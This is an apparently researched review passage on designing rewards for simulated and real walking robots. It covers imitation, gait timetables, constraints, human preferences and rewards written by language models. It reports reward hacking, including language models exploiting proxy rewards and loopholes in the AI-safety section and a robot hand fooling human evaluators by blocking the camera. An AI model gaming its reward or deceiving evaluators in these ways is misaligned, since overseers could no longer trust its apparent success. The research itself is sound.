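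### Striking cases and subtle loopholes

Most of the evidence about walking robots is anecdotal. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because the behaviour was surprising, so the collection can't show how often an ordinary walking reward goes wrong. Pan and colleagues give a rate, five out of nine, but for proxies they deliberately made faulty.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked instead at rewards that researchers had written in earnest. They reviewed 19 papers on learning to drive and found no catastrophic loopholes. They attribute this to trial and error, where the designer trains an agent, watches it, adjusts the reward and repeats. All eight research groups that described their process had worked this way. A designer would notice and fix a reward that made a car drive in circles, but could miss a subtle loophole that limits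 performance without dominating it. In one paper, the reward encouraged a racing car to always stay in the middle of the track, so it didn't take the best line. Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist is a similar case.

Tuning a reward by trial and error also fits it to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning. If so, abrupt changes like the one on the highway ramp could first appear in the final run, after the designer has stopped adjusting the reward.

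Some researchers dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they wrongly imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function. The objection is sound for walking robots. A walker that scoots along on its torso has broken no rule, and the remedy is to change the reward, the episode rules or the simulated physics.

Knox and colleagues propose a way to check a reward function without training an agent. The designer picks two attempts at the task, one of which people would clearly prefer, and calculates whether that one has the higher return. For driving, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the reward functions they examined, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

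A designer can find a flaw in a reward before training by comparing the totals it gives two behaviours. On the Humanoid, for example, the two could be an upright walk at 1 metre per second and a one-legged hop at 1.1, both lasting the whole episode. Leaving out the penalties for effort and contact, the default reward gives the walk 6,250 points and the hop 6,375, which is a flaw if the designer wants walking. Standing still and running 9 metres before a fall are less useful to compare, because people may disagree about which is better. A fall does no harm in a simulator but may break a real robot.

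A second check measures how much risk a reward accepts. It looks for the chance of success p at which trying earns the same on average as doing nothing:

return of doing nothing = p · return of success + (1 − p) · return of failure

Suppose the Humanoid either walks at 1 metre per second to the end of the episode, for 6,250 points, or falls at step 200, for 1,250. Standing still earns 5,000, so the reward favours walking if more than 75% of attempts succeed. With discounting at γ = 0.99, it favours walking even if every attempt ends in a fall at step 200. Knox and colleagues left discounting out when they analysed nine driving rewards. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one came from a racing game.

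These checks cover only the attempts the designer thinks of, and few would think of a robot sliding along on its hips. When odd behaviour turns up after training, Knox and colleagues suggest editing it out of a recorded attempt and recalculating the return. If the original has a higher return than the edited version, the reward probably contains a loophole.

### Why AI safety researchers study these cases

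In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking among five research problems about accidents in AI systems. They argued that correcting one reward at a time would not be enough because the cases shared general causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only in part and measures that stop tracking the goal under strong optimisation. They also expected the problem to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Recent evidence from language models supports the concern but doesn't establish a general trend. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning,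 in 13.9 per cent, but warns that such rates depend on the task and the test set-up. Other researchers now plant loopholes to count how often a model uses them. *SimHack* (2026) gives a coding model full reward either for solving the problem or for passing a weaker check, and a program labels every answer as correct, hacked or neither. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) repeats training across several AI judges and starting points, and records when the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts first rises by at least five percentage points and stays up at the next check.

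## Specifying the gait with reference motions, constraints and human judgement

Under the Humanoid's default reward, a one-legged hop at 1.1 metres per second scores higher than a walk at 1 metre per second. A designer who prefers the walk has to supply information about how the body should move. This can be a recording of a person, a schedule for when each foot touches the ground, a set of constraints, a penalty on energy use or a person's choice between two videos.

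### Copying a recorded movement

A reference motion is a recorded or authored movement, held as a sequence of poses. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, wrote a reward for copying one that many later systems adapt. At each step, the program compares the simulated body with the pose that the recording has reached by then:

r = 0.65 · pose + 0.10 · joint speed + 0.15 · hands and feet + 0.10 · centre of mass

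Each term is a bell-shaped kernel that gives 1 for a perfect match. The two largest are

pose = exp( −2 · Σ angle error² )

hands and feet = exp( −40 · Σ position error² )

with angles in radians and positions in metres. If all 12 of the character's joints are 0.1 radians (6 degrees) off, the pose term is 0.79. At 0.3 radians (17 degrees), it is 0.12. The policy also receives a clock value that runs from 0 to 1 over the clip, so it can tell which pose comes next.

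The character learned a natural walk from a 1.26-second walking clip, earning 98.5 per cent of the maximum reward. Training took 61 million steps, or about 23 days of simulated time. The same reward and weights also worked for running, cartwheels and backflips.

The reward depended heavily on two episode rules. One started each attempt at a random point in the clip, so the character could experience the middle of a backflip before it could jump. The other ended the attempt when the torso or head touched the ground. The researchers removed each rule in turn and scored the results from 0 to 1:

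| Movement | Both rules | Always starts at the beginning | No early end after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Walking hardly needed either rule. When episodes did not end early, characters learning some of the other skills could fall over and imitate the movement on the ground, since many of the joint angles still matched. The character learning the backflip only made a small backward hop and stayed upright, yet it scored 0.73, which seems close to success.

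Copying alone isn't enough to accomplish a task reliably. When the character had to kick a target, it hit 99 per cent of the time with a reward of 0.7 parts copying and 0.3 parts task, 55 per cent with the task reward alone, and 19 per cent with copying alone. In a throwing task, the task reward alone did best, at 93 per cent against 75 for the mixture, because the character ran to the target carrying the ball.

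The clock runs at a fixed rate, so a character that stumbles can't take an extra half-second to recover without falling behind the recording. The clip also may not suit the situation. A simulated Atlas robot that copied a flat-ground walk climbed stairs, but awkwardly. No reward for copying can help if the robot physically can't perform the movement, as with Bora's leg lift.

### Rewarding a style instead of a clip

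Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, removed the clock. A second network, the discriminator, receives two successive moments of movement and returns a number D. Its training pushes D towards 1 for pairs from the recordings and towards −1 for pairs from the simulated character. The character's style reward is

r = max[ 0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)² ]

A pair earns a reward of 1 if its discriminator score D is 1, 0.75 if D is 0, and nothing if D is −1. The character learns to move in ways that raise D while the discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart, so the reward function keeps changing during training. The researchers gave the style and task rewards equal weight.

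The designer no longer has to choose which clip the humanoid should copy at each moment. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, about seven minutes of motion, a humanoid learned to walk at around 1 metre per second, jog at 2.5 and run at 4.5, and earned 90 per cent of the maximum task reward. The recordings still limit what the humanoid will do for the task. With only walking clips, it earned 46 per cent, because it never ran and couldn't reach the higher speeds.

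Direct tracking copies single clips more accurately than the discriminator method, which had the larger average error on 18 of 20 movements. The gap for walking was small, with an error of 3.0 centimetres per joint for the discriminator method and 1.8 for direct tracking.

It also created new loopholes. Instead of learning a front flip, the character learned to shuffle forward and avoid falling. Tracking methods can prevent this by ending the attempt when the pose strays too far from the recording, but without a clock there is no set pose to compare with at each moment. When the discriminator received poses without velocities, the character held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. With a large and varied set of clips, a policy tends to imitate a few and ignore the rest, which is called mode collapse.

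A fixed style can also get in the way on rough ground. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *T-GMP*, argue that a prior learned without regard to terrain penalises the very deviations a robot needs to stay up. They recorded people on each type of terrain, then gave the discriminator a map of the ground near the robot, so that the style it rewards depends on where the robot is. They compared the result with plain reinforcement learning and standard AMP on a simulated full-size humanoid:

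| Terrain | Plain reinforcement learning | Standard AMP | Terrain-dependent style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow beam | 80% | 87% | 97% |
| Stairs, up | 86% | 89% | 96% |
| Stairs, down | 86% | 83% | 94% |

When the robot went down stairs, standard AMP did slightly worse than no style reward at all. The new method's advantage there came partly from a hand-written penalty for bad footholds. Without it, the robot kicked the edges of stairs and slid off them, and its success rate fell from 94 to 86 per cent.

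A related approach infers a reward function from demonstrations and reuses it. In *Infer and Adapt*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to infer a reward that explains how a simulated Cassie robot walked on flat ground. New policies trained on rough terrain with that reward walked faster and more robustly than policies trained with a hand-written one. The demonstrations came from a policy trained with a three-term copying reward, so the inferred reward probably contains much of what the researchers had written by hand.

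### Tracking on real humanoids

Direct tracking has become a common way to train physical humanoids. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) uses four equally weighted tracking terms for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. Three penalties cover joint limits, abrupt commands and collisions between body parts.

The program also shifts the reference motion horizontally to the robot's position and turns it to face the same way, but keeps the recorded height. Small errors add up on hardware, and a robot that has drifted a metre sideways shouldn't lunge back to its recorded position.

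Liao and colleagues trained on recordings that last several minutes each. When they moved the policies to a different simulator, all 25 recordings they chose at random ran to the end. A Unitree G1 humanoid then performed 29 difficult excerpts, including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn, all with the same settings. The main remaining failures came from errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, for example while it was getting up from the floor. They list which excerpts the robot performed but give no fall rates for repeated attempts.

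Part of the success came from choosing where attempts start. The program divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more often from pieces where the robot had been failing. Training on three long recordings then took 8,000 to 10,000 updates, whereas without this change it had still failed after 30,000, stuck at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balance.

The reward averages errors over body parts, which can hide a single bad limb, much as averaging hid the failed hip in Bora's curriculum. Suppose the program tracks ten parts with a kernel width of 0.3 metres, and one hand is half a metre out of place. The position term falls only from 1 to 0.76. The 2018 reward summed the errors, and the same mistake would have cut its hands-and-feet term to almost zero. Liao and colleagues compensate with a termination rule that ends the attempt if a hand or foot is at the wrong height.

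Some 2026 systems use longer lists. *MimicAll* (2026) trains trackers for several humanoid models, and *ECHO* (2026) turns written instructions into movements for a humanoid to track.

| System | Tracking terms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMimic (2018) | 4 | none, unless there is a task |
| BeyondMimic (2025) | 4 | 3 |
| MimicAll (2026) | 10 | 6 |
| ECHO (2026) | 9 | 8 |

The 2018 form is also still in use. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) adapts it by adding penalties. There is still no standard size for the alive bonus. ECHO gives 3 points a step for survival and 6.5 for perfect tracking, while the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.1 for survival.

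Researchers also disagree about whether to reward the robot for being in the right place. HoloMotion-1 switches off the rewards for absolute position and orientation and scores the speed of the robot's base instead. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, object that if the reward leaves out how the base moves through space, walking forward and marching in place can become indistinguishable.

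The weights of MimicAll's ten tracking terms add up to 6 points. Suppose the recorded walk moves at 1 metre per second, the robot marches on the spot in perfect time with it, and the kernels have the usual form exp(−error²/width²).

| How the program measures position | Points for marching in place | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of base and body parts, but not the base's position | 4.9 of 5.5 | 89% |
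| The base's position as well | 4.9 of 6 | 81% |
| The position of every body part in the room as well | 3.9 of 6 | 64% |

Zeng and colleagues chose the strictest version, in which the robot has to reproduce the whole movement in fixed room coordinates. They trained on 102 million frames of human movement, about 570 hours. On movements kept out of training, the average position error of the tracked body points was over 10 per cent lower than that of existing controllers when commands were relative to the robot, and 82 per cent lower when commands were relative to the room. The 82 per cent difference is probably due in part to the controllers used for comparison, since several of them had no reward for staying in the right place.

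### A timetable for the feet

A designer without a recording can specify only when each foot should be on the ground. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, built a reward on the observation that a swinging foot moves but carries no force, while a standing foot carries force but doesn't move. A clock runs through a repeating cycle. For each foot, the program does one of two things:

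- in the swing part of the cycle, it penalises force on the foot and ignores the foot's speed
- in the stance part, it penalises the foot's speed and ignores the force

The gait then depends on how far apart the two feet are in the cycle. The robot walks or runs when the offset is half a cycle, hops on both feet when there is no offset, and gallops when the offset is in between. Skipping needs four parts per cycle instead of two. The switch between parts is gradual, which the researchers found made learning more stable. The policy receives the clock as an input.

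The timetable lowers the reward for standing still. In the researchers' combined reward, the foot terms have a weight of 0.4, the speed and heading terms have a weight of 0.3, and the robot receives a constant 1 point a step. A robot that stands still when it should walk at 1 metre per second always has one foot carrying force during its swing, so it loses 0.4 points a step. It loses another 0.26 for missing the target speed. Ignoring the smaller terms, standing still earns 0.34 points a step and a perfect walk earns 1.

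However, the force penalty, 1 − exp(−F²/100) with F in newtons, is nearly flat at high forces. It reaches 0.63 at 10 newtons and 0.998 at 25, so a robot that reduces the load on a swinging foot from 150 newtons to 50 gains practically no reward. The reward increases noticeably only once the foot has almost left the ground.

The method worked on the physical Cassie, which walked, ran, hopped, galloped and skipped without any reference motion. While moving, one policy could switch between all of these gaits except skipping. Cassie also ran down five stairs without any sensor that could detect them. Training each policy took 150 million timesteps and 24 to 36 hours.

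When one policy had to learn several gaits, it often stuttered instead of hopping with its feet together. The timetable doesn't specify where the feet should be, so the researchers added a penalty for feet that are far apart during a hop. The timetable doesn't specify foot height either, so the swing term rewards a foot that rises a millimetre as much as one that clears a kerb.

A fixed rhythm also costs some freedom, and Digit's clock-based policy recovered less well from forward and backward pulls than its one-foot policy.

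Harnack, Lüth and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking*, specified the order of events in a stride without fixing their timing. They modelled a walker as two stiff legs joined at the hip. Each leg can lean forward or back and swing forward or back, which gives 16 combinations, and a normal stride passes through four of them in a fixed order. The robot earned +1 for following that order and −1 for leaving it. With this reward it learned faster and ended up walking faster, but the model has only two joints, and a humanoid has far more combinations to describe.

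### Limits in place of penalty weights

A penalty sets a price on bad behaviour, and the robot will pay it whenever the gain elsewhere is larger. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, replaced most penalties with constraints, which set a limit. The learner solves

maximise J(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every constraint k

where J is the expected discounted reward, C_k is the expected discounted cost of violating constraint k, and d_k is the limit. Only three reward terms remain: matching the commanded velocity, low torque and smooth commands.

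Some constraints cap the probability of an event, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, a knee touching the ground or the body tilting too far. The designer can specify a trot by capping the probability that foot contacts depart from a timetable. Other constraints cap an average, such as the average speed at which planted feet slip. The designer can set limits in physical units, for example by requiring feet to rise at least 0.1 metres, and can read many joint limits from the robot's description file.

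For each constraint, the training algorithm adds log(d_k − C_k)/t to the objective, where C_k is the cost, d_k is its limit and t sets how steep the barrier is. The term changes little while the cost is well below the limit, but falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches it. With t = 1, the term is 0 when the gap between cost and limit is 1, −2.3 when it is 0.1 and −4.6 when it is 0.01.

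An untrained robot violates almost every constraint, and the logarithm is undefined beyond the limit. The researchers therefore use a temporary limit slightly above the current policy's cost. If the final limit is 1 and the current cost is 40, the temporary limit might be 40.5. This limit falls to 1 as the robot improves.

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, changing only the reward weight on torque, whose starting value they set from each robot's mass. They say that tuning a conventional reward often takes several months, far longer than the two days the ANYmal researchers estimated for walking. The saving is smaller than the count of three reward terms suggests, because the designer must also choose limits for more than ten constraints. But a limit of 0.1 metres has the same meaning on any robot, unlike a reward weight such as −0.25.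 *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) later applied constrained learning to Bolt, a two-legged robot with points for feet.

Constraints create a new loophole because the agent can use up whatever a limit allows. If the average slipping speed must stay below 0.1 metres per second, a foot can slide at 1 metre per second for nearly a tenth of the time. A 1 per cent cap on knee contacts allows ten in a 1,000-step episode, and discounting makes later ones count less towards the cap. Constraints also don't prevent behaviour that the designer didn't think to limit.

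### Gaits that come from saving energy

Another way to avoid describing the gait is to penalize energy use. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) rewarded a four-legged robot for keeping to a target speed and staying up, and subtracted the mechanical power of its motors. The reward had no term for the feet. The robot walked at low speed, trotted at medium speed and changed to a bouncing gait at high speed. On rough ground its steps became irregular, as animals' steps do.

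Some invented figures for power, in watts, show how a single price can select different gaits:

| Speed | Walk | Trot | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.9 m/s | 120 | 90 | 130 |
| 1.5 m/s | 300 | 190 | 160 |

At each speed, the gait that uses the least energy earns the highest reward. The differences between gaits matter only once the robot can move at roughly the right speed, so the energy term doesn't help an untrained robot learn to walk. If the energy penalty is too large, the robot gets the most reward by standing still.

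Mechanical power also leaves out some of the energy a real motor uses. A robot holding a deep crouch isn't moving its joints, so its mechanical power is zero, but its motors still draw current and heat up. Squared torque, which Kim and colleagues penalise, is above zero during the crouch. If the program sums power across all the joints, the negative power from braking one joint also offsets the positive power from driving another.

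### Choosing between two clips

People can often recognise a good movement without being able to describe it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned that ability into a reward function. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot practises, and the program cuts short clips of one or two seconds from its attempts.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the better one, or answers that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
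3. A network, the reward model, learns to give each step a score that explains those choices, and the robot trains on the scores.

The reward model adds up its scores over each clip, giving totals R_A and R_B, and predicts

probability that the person prefers A = e^(R_A) / ( e^(R_A) + e^(R_B) )

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will pick A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so that one mistaken choice can't force an extreme score.

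With this method, a simulated Hopper learned to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's announcement, the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. A HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

On standard walking tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those from the benchmark's own reward, though with more variation between runs. On the Ant, human answers worked better than answers a program generated from the benchmark reward. The evaluators had instructions to prefer an upright robot, and this helped more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright.

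Only the difference between totals affects the prediction, so the comparisons don't determine whether the model adds a constant to every step. If a fall ends the episode, a positive constant acts as an alive bonus and a negative one encourages falling. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing early termination in their tasks with a penalty that the reward model had to learn from the comparisons.

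The learned reward is limited by what the evaluator can see. In one task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI reported that the researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A walking robot could exploit the same weakness by dragging the foot that its body hides from the camera.

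More recent work reduces the human labour. *LAPP* (2025) trains four-legged robots from preferences, which a language model supplies after reading records of the robots' states. The researchers used it to control gait patterns and rhythm, and to teach a backflip that hand-written rewards had failed to produce. A camera angle can't affect the language model's judgements, but they can miss anything the records leave out.

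### How much signal, and which loophole

These methods differ greatly in how much information the designer supplies. A 1.26-second walking clip at 30 poses a second holds 38 poses of 34 numbers each, or nearly 1,300 numbers. Nine hundred human choices between pairs of clips supply at most 900 bits, equivalent to about 28 numbers stored at 32 bits each. A gait timetable needs only a cycle length, the share of the cycle each foot spends swinging and the offset between feet, and an energy penalty needs one weight.

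| Method | Signal for a robot that can't yet walk | New loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a clip | strong, especially if attempts start mid-movement | matching most of the poses but missing the difficult part |
| Discriminator | moderate, but vanishes if every movement scores −1 | repeating an easy part of the recordings |
| Foot timetable | moderate, but flat until a foot is nearly unloaded | correct timing with badly placed feet |
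| Constraints | none towards walking, but they rule out many bad gaits | using up the permitted violations |
| Energy charge | none, and a high price favours standing | effort that the power formula doesn't count |
| Human comparisons | depends on whether early clips differ visibly | looking right from the camera's position |

The information a method supplies also affects how easily a designer can detect its loopholes. With a reference motion, a program can compare every joint with the recording after training. This check would have flagged the backward hop, because the body never turned over. A timetable allows a similar check of foot positions if the designer decides beforehand where the feet should go. Human comparisons provide no reference to check against. The evaluators have already approved the misleading behaviour, so showing them more clips from the same camera will tend to confirm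 the mistake. A second camera angle, or a sensor reading such as the force under each foot, gives them evidence that wasn't used in training.

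## Rewards written and revised by language models

Designers usually develop a walking reward by trial and error, training a policy, watching the result and then revising the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way. Researchers have since used language models for much of this work. The models write the reward as a program and revise it after each round of training.

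Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward tuned by trial and error works only for the learner it was tuned on. They used the hungry-and-thirsty grid world of Singh and colleagues, where the reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained a simple learner on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agent stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. When they ranked 107 rewards under each of four algorithms, only the rankings for PPO and a closely related algorithm agreed noticeably, with a correlation of 0.25.

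They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The algorithms could learn from the plain metric, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping. In 53 per cent of cases the final reward made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout of the grid.

Most of the faulty rewards came from ranking situations by how good they seemed. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step. Eating earns 0.7 a step more, but thirst returns after about ten steps, and the walk back to the water earns 1.3 a step less than drinking. If food and water are nine steps apart, the meal gains about 7 points and the walk back loses about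 12, so the best policy is to drink forever. The Humanoid that stands still for its alive bonus has the same problem, because each reward looks reasonable for a single step but the total favours the wrong behaviour.

### Searching over reward programs

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the loop with GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest model:

1. The program gives the language model a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's state and commands. It leaves out any existing reward.
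2. The model writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns its total and the value of every term separately.
3. PPO trains a policy on each reward, and the program scores the policies on the task metric.
4. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and lists how each of its terms, and the metric, changed during training.
5. The model receives that reward and those records, and writes 16 revised versions.

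One search has five rounds of 16 rewards, 80 in total, and the researchers ran five searches per task. Writing 16 rewards at once also makes it unlikely that bugs will cause every program in a round to fail. If 70 per cent of the programs crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be only 0.3 per cent.

The records in step 4 help the model identify why a reward failed. For example, if the effort penalty stays near zero throughout training while the speed term climbs, the penalty is probably too weak to matter. A final score can't show this, and when the researchers fed back only the task metric, the average score on nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

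They tested Eureka on those nine tasks and on 20 more for a pair of simulated robot hands. Its rewards outperformed the hand-written ones on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The PPO settings suited the hand-written rewards, which makes the result more impressive. However, the search used the same metric to pick its rewards as was used for the comparison, and it had many attempts at each task.

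Ma and colleagues found that, on the tasks they tried, starting the search from a hand-written reward worked better than using that reward unchanged or searching from scratch. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

They also replaced the metric with a person's written comments while training a humanoid to run. Twenty people who were new to the project compared videos of the resulting robot and the one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower.

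### Making the rewards work on a real robot

A reward that scores well in simulation can produce a policy that fails on hardware. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran a policy from plain Eureka on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and it failed to walk. A simulated robot can often score higher by overdriving its motors, so a search that selects rewards only by simulation score tends to drop the terms that protect the motors.

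The researchers added a safety instruction to the prompt, asking for stable, smooth movement. They preferred this to adding penalties afterwards, because a penalty that is too large relative to the other reward terms makes a robot overcautious. They also had the language model choose how to randomise the simulator's physics. The program first changes one physical quantity at a time and records the values at which the trained policy still succeeds. The model then picks ranges inside those limits. For example, it chose low values for bounciness on the grounds that the task wasn't about bouncing.

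The table gives results on a real five-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Training set-up | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka reward, fixed physics | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| Reward with safety instruction, fixed physics | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Same reward, model picks ranges without tested limits | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Same reward, model picks ranges within tested limits (average of 16) | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
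| The best of those 16 | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |
| Hand-written reward and ranges | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

Most of the gain over plain Eureka came from the safety instruction, before any randomisation. Badly chosen randomisation ranges then undid that gain. Without the tested limits, 15 of the 16 policies were so jerky that the researchers counted them as not moving.

The comparison with the hand-written set-up slightly favors DrEureka. The policy trained with the hand-written reward had to follow many speeds, while DrEureka's policies had to learn only one. The researchers also could not tell in simulation which of the 16 policies would be best, so they tested all of them on the robot.

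### Replacing the score with a video judge

Eureka needs a task metric, but many instructions have no good one. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the metric with a vision-language model. Their system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, the model scores videos of each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model revises both the reward and the wording of the subtasks.

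In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. An early policy delivered the package by leaning its torso on it. The model gave the subtask about hand contact a score of 0.5 and rewrote the reward so that the robot earned points for moving the box only in proportion to

bilateral contact = min( left-hand contact, right-hand contact )

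If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.45 but the minimum is 0, so the robot gets no reward from this term for pushing with one hand or with its torso. The robot had reached full success on the benchmark's own test, but its behaviour scored only 0.30 out of 1 for matching the instruction. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68. Eureka scored 0.28, partly because its robot threw the package.

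On four such whole-body tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate of 0.42 was slightly below Eureka's. Another vision-language model produced the instruction scores, so RDA was evaluated by a model much like the one used to judge it during training. RDA also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from trying to throw it.

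*E-SDS* (Yalcin, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) applies video feedback to walking, training a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on four terrains. A vision-language model received frames from a demonstration video and statistics about the ground, such as how much of it was gaps. The program collected these statistics by placing 1,000 simulated robots on the terrain for ten seconds and reading their sensors. The model then wrote and revised rewards over three rounds, which took about 99 minutes per terrain.

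The researchers compared the result with a hand-written reward of 13 terms, whose policy had the same sensors, and with a "blind" version that had no terrain information in either the reward or the policy. These are the results on stairs:

| Measure | E-SDS | Hand-written reward | Blind version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso contact rate (falls) | 0 | 0 | 333 |
| Exploration score | 10.9 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
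| Velocity error | 0.66 | 0.73 | 2.28 |

Only the E-SDS robot walked down the stairs. The robot with the hand-written reward stayed at the top, and the blind one kept falling. No single measure is enough to identify the successful robot, since the one that stayed at the top had nearly the same velocity error and the blind one had the best exploration score.

Yalcin and colleagues report that E-SDS cut velocity error by 51.9 to 82.6 per cent on all terrains, but their figures support that range on only three, with a reduction of about 9 per cent on stairs. The hand-written reward had its largest error, 2.2, on the easiest terrain, which suggests that it was poorly suited to this set-up. The blind version lacked both sensors and terrain statistics, so the test can't separate the value of a better reward from the value of sensing the stairs. All the tests were in simulation.

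*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) stores every attempt in a tree, with the reward, the policy, comments on its video and the lessons drawn from it, whereas Eureka builds each round on the current best reward. ROOT can therefore go back to an earlier partial success when a revision makes things worse. The tasks included making an Ant crawl sideways like a crab and making a four-legged Unitree Go2 trot, pace or canter.

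A panel of three vision-language models rated how well each policy matched its description. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5 over seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. For the five tasks that specified a gait, the researchers also measured gait accuracy from simulator data such as foot contacts. On three of these tasks, accuracy averaged 51 per cent for the full system, 11 per cent without the stored history, and 2 per cent with both the history and the video comments removed. Human raters preferred ROOT's gaits in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of one selected policy, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the search ran again.

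The researchers also transferred one trotting policy to a physical Go2, which kept a trot's alternating diagonal pattern. The robot's rhythm was more regular with this policy than with the manufacturer's controller or a controller trained on a hand-written reward.

### Six methods under the same conditions

These papers' gains can't be compared directly because each paper used its own tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) addresses this with BIRD, a benchmark that rebuilds published methods from shared parts. The paper compares six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward and one learning algorithm for each benchmark. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

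REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines their members, was the strongest method. It came first on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. There was no consistent difference between the others. CARD did worse, but by less than would be expected from its using about a tenth of the simulated experience.

They then switched 30 individual design choices on and off over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

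- testing each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
- summarising the feedback before the language model reads it
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

Two central features of Eureka, the simulator's source code and the term-by-term records, are missing from this list. Both may have mattered more for GPT-4 in 2023 than for a much stronger model, but the researchers didn't vary the language model, so they can't tell whether this is so. A choice can also have a real effect that is too uneven to show up clearly in nine tasks.

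Combining simple choices helped, however. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and settled on five additions. Over all 21 tasks, the version that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward came first, and the version that ranks them by video alone came second. Both kept their places when the researchers left out the development tasks.

The search doesn't work by rediscovering the expert's reward. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's expert reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means the two rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. Five rounds of revision generally brought the rewards no closer, and closeness did not predict how well the trained robot scored. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best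 training reward depends on the learner. BIRD never tests whether a reward written for one algorithm still works with another, so the problem that Booth and colleagues found remains open.

### High scores without walking

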